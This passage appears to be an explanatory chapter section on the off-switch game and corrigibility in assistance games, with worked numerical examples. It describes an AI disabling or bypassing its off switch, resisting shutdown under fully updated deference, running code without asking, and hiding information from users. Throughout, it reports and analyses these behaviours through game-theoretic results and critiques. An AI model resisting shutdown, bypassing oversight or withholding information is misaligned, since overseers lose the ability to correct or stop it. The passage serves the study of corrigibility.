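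*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids inferring a goal. Like the door-opening robot of Du and colleagues, its assistant aims to increase what the person can do next. When helping to write a program, it learns to complete the predictable text and stop where the next step becomes uncertain, leaving that decision to the person.

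## Whether a robot unsure of the reward accepts correction

In DAgger, the expert corrects the robot only during training. The finished policy predicts what the expert would do and doesn't evaluate whether people should be able to stop it, so engineers have to add a brake or an off switch. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2022) makes a stronger claim for CIRL, listing among its results that machines solving an assistance game allow people to switch them off.

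A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and helped to develop CIRL, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, the robot has this reason if it can plan well enough to work out that it can't deliver coffee while it is off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, without giving the human a chance to intervene; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. As in any CIRL game, both players receive the same reward.

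Suppose a gardening robot is about to cut down a tree. There is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants the tree gone, in which case cutting it down is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the owner loves the tree, in which case cutting it down is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Owner wants it gone | Owner loves it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
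| defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because it avoids a 40 percent chance of losing 10. In general, if the human always makes the right choice, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}.

The first term is the gain from deferring rather than switching off (6 in the example), and the second is the gain from deferring rather than acting (4). Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch. If the action could turn out good or bad, deferring is strictly better than either acting or switching off.

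The result depends on the human's choice being related to U. If a falling branch had an even chance of hitting the switch while the robot waited, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, so the robot would do better to act at once.

Whether the robot defers also depends on how unsure it is. If its belief about U is normally distributed with a mean of 2, deferring has an advantage of about 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10, but less than 0.01 when it is 1. In the second case, even a small penalty for asking would make acting without asking the better choice.

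### When the human makes mistakes

If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − p) − 0.4 × 10p = 6 − 10p.

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot should bypass the owner once p exceeds 0.4. If the robot were 99 percent sure that the owner wanted the tree gone, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9 − 10p, so it should bypass the owner if the error rate exceeded 1 percent. A robot that is certain of U should defer only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider bypassing the human sometimes acceptable. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

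Missing a bad action and stopping a good one don't affect the value of deferring equally. In the tree example, deferring to an inattentive owner who catches only one bad action in four, but never stops a good one, is worth 3, which is still better than acting. Deferring to a nervous owner who catches every bad action but also stops 70 percent of the good ones is worth only 1.8, so the robot has more reason to bypass the nervous owner.

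Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose mistakes are more common when less is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) its slope. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the human is more likely to allow better actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also studies robots that can't rely on the human being rational.

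Making the robot very unsure strengthens its reason to defer, but also makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it was then more likely to propose a poor one.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from a signal the human sends. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty isn't always enough. For example, the gardening robot doesn't leave the switch alone once p exceeds 0.4.

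### A sign error in the reward

These results assume the robot's probabilities are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need an off switch when something else has failed, possibly the program that calculates the reward.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates its value as either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Even with the best possible instructions, that average is about −1.

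An ordinary off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores the command. Learning more about θ doesn't help either, because the error is in how the robot turns θ into a reward.

Carey considers several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command. The human then orders the safe option and presses the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot will take it.
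- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Working robots then shut down too, and nothing gets done.
- They can pay the robot, on shutdown, exactly what it expected to earn by continuing. It then has no strong preference, so a tiny benefit is enough to make it avoid the switch. It might, for example, find another use for the switch's parts.

This criticism does not refute Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which does not cover robots with the wrong model. They themselves warn that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct. As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot follow orders for a set period and then check how well its model predicts them. Carey replies that the check protects only against the kinds of error it can detect.

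A robot that considered both signs possible could learn from the human's orders which was right. But Carey argues that no robot can reason about every possible reward, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which may contain a mistake. He builds the fault into his example, so the example can't show how often such faults would occur, but it does show that uncertainty about θ doesn't protect against errors elsewhere in the model. Even with the right list of goals, a robot can be impossible to correct if it misreads the human's actions, as the literal robot did with the blocks.

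### A robot that has learned all it can

The off-switch game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the gardening robot can disable its switch, watch the owner for a week, and then cut the tree down only if the owner wants it gone. If watching always reveals what the owner wants and doesn't reduce the reward, this plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as deferring to an owner who never errs. If the owner errs 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 5, and the robot should disable the switch.

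Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made this into a general objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. A robot might let people shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it could do even better by learning this from them first. After that, it would have no further reason to defer. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

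Designers can't prevent this by making the robot believe that it can't learn its goal from people, because the robot defers only because it expects people's choices to reflect that goal. If their choices are informative enough to justify deferring, the robot can also learn from them. If nothing can resolve its uncertainty, it will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had a fixed reward.

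None of this does any harm if the robot learns the right goal, but it could learn everything it can and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

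Russell replied that this AI has a badly chosen prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. In his proposal, the AI starts with a weak prior over possible rewards and gradually converges. While it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that is 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve without the AI.

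Russell also argued that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action in the off-switch game. Unless the AI is certain that people will allow it, it should announce this plan too and leave the switch working. People might object if the AI was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell asked what the issue would be if observing were guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring once it expects to gain more by acting on what it knows than by gathering more evidence, which can happen long before it is certain of the reward. He expects that for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the average of the rewards the AI still considers possible would then be far from what people value. If someone did find a perfect rule, the AI would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

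According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Russell's point about observing answers the objection as long as the human rarely errs and the AI's model is sound, which are the conditions of the original theorem. His 99.9 percent figure assumes that the small difference is measured by how much value people would lose. But a reward can match people's wishes almost perfectly in familiar situations and still be badly wrong in the unusual ones that a powerful planner might bring about. If the model is wrong in that way, uncertainty within it won't keep the switch working, as Carey also argues. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference depends on the agent's other sources of information as well as on well-calibrated uncertainty.

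### Deleting files with half the facts

A robot may also bypass a perfectly rational human when its model is right, if each knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has a program for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program was written for 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the program in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

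| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. The user's best reply is to refuse on 1.0, where running the program yields −1 on average, and to allow it on 2.0, where running it yields 2 on average. The overall average is then 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and so allows it on 2.0 and refuses it on 1.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. Legacy code runs on 2.0 in a quarter of cases, and in those cases the assistant does something the user would have stopped if they had known all the facts.

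Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know, and that it never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information to add. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. They show this with an example involving three operating systems. When the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks before running code. When the user knows the full number, it asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking.

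Enough communication can solve the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a little communication can make things worse. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always asking to hardly ever asking when it is allowed one extra kind of message.

The best plan leaves the human no worse off on average, but Garber and colleagues argue that one could still object to it because the reward in the game may not capture everything the human cares about. Their theorems also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round, and do not establish how often such cases occur in practice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for oversight. In its off-switch case,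 asking every time is worse than asking selectively, partly because a request made every time carries no information.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

Whether the human presses the switch depends on what they can see, which the assistant may be able to change. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines when an assistant that shares the human's reward would still hide information from them. The paper counts an action as interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world.

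If both players follow the best joint plan, an assistant without private information never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine, with an even chance of failure. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a report, the human's best choice is not to run it. If the assistant turns on error messages first, the human runs the experiment only when it will work, and the average value rises from 0 to 0.5. By contrast, RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages, according to earlier work that Emmons and colleagues cite.

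They find three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might interfere:

- *It knows something it can't say.* A user asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. If four out of ten will, a user who picks at random succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the assistant removes the other six from the list, the user always succeeds.
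- *It wants to learn a preference.* A user has to choose between two similar computers. The assistant makes one look like a different type, so that the choice reveals which type the user prefers. It can then choose correctly for the user later.
- *The user makes mistakes.* One of two settings is better, by either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects a difference of 4. If the user chooses by the exp(βQ) rule with β = 1, the average reward is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the user often errs when the difference is only 1.

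The first reason disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, and the second if the user can also state their preferences. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

They also simulated a user choosing among five products, where the assistant could hide some of what the user would otherwise see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything reduced the average reward. The more private information it had, the more hiding helped. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid all but one product, in effect making the choice itself.

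This makes oversight harder even when every omission is meant to help the user. A user can't tell from the shortened list alone whether the assistant removed versions that don't work or versions it wrongly believes don't work. If the assistant is wrong, the user may never see the evidence that would lead them to correct it.

### Deference as a separate goal

A CIRL robot defers only when it expects deferring to increase the reward. Some researchers have recently looked for a basis for oversight that doesn't depend on the robot being unsure what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an AI that doesn't try to infer people's reward should act and when it should ask, given that people have limited capacity to check its work.

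*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets separate goals for obeying commands, keeping the switch accessible, and telling the truth. The second goal addresses Carey's example of a robot that was programmed to obey the switch but avoided it. Programmers could still write these goals incorrectly, but Carey argued that it is safer for shutdown to depend on one small part that people can verify than on the robot's entire prior and reward function.

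The paper also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are logically independent. An agent that always obeys the off switch can do harm if nobody presses it in time, and an agent that ignores the switch can still do good on average.
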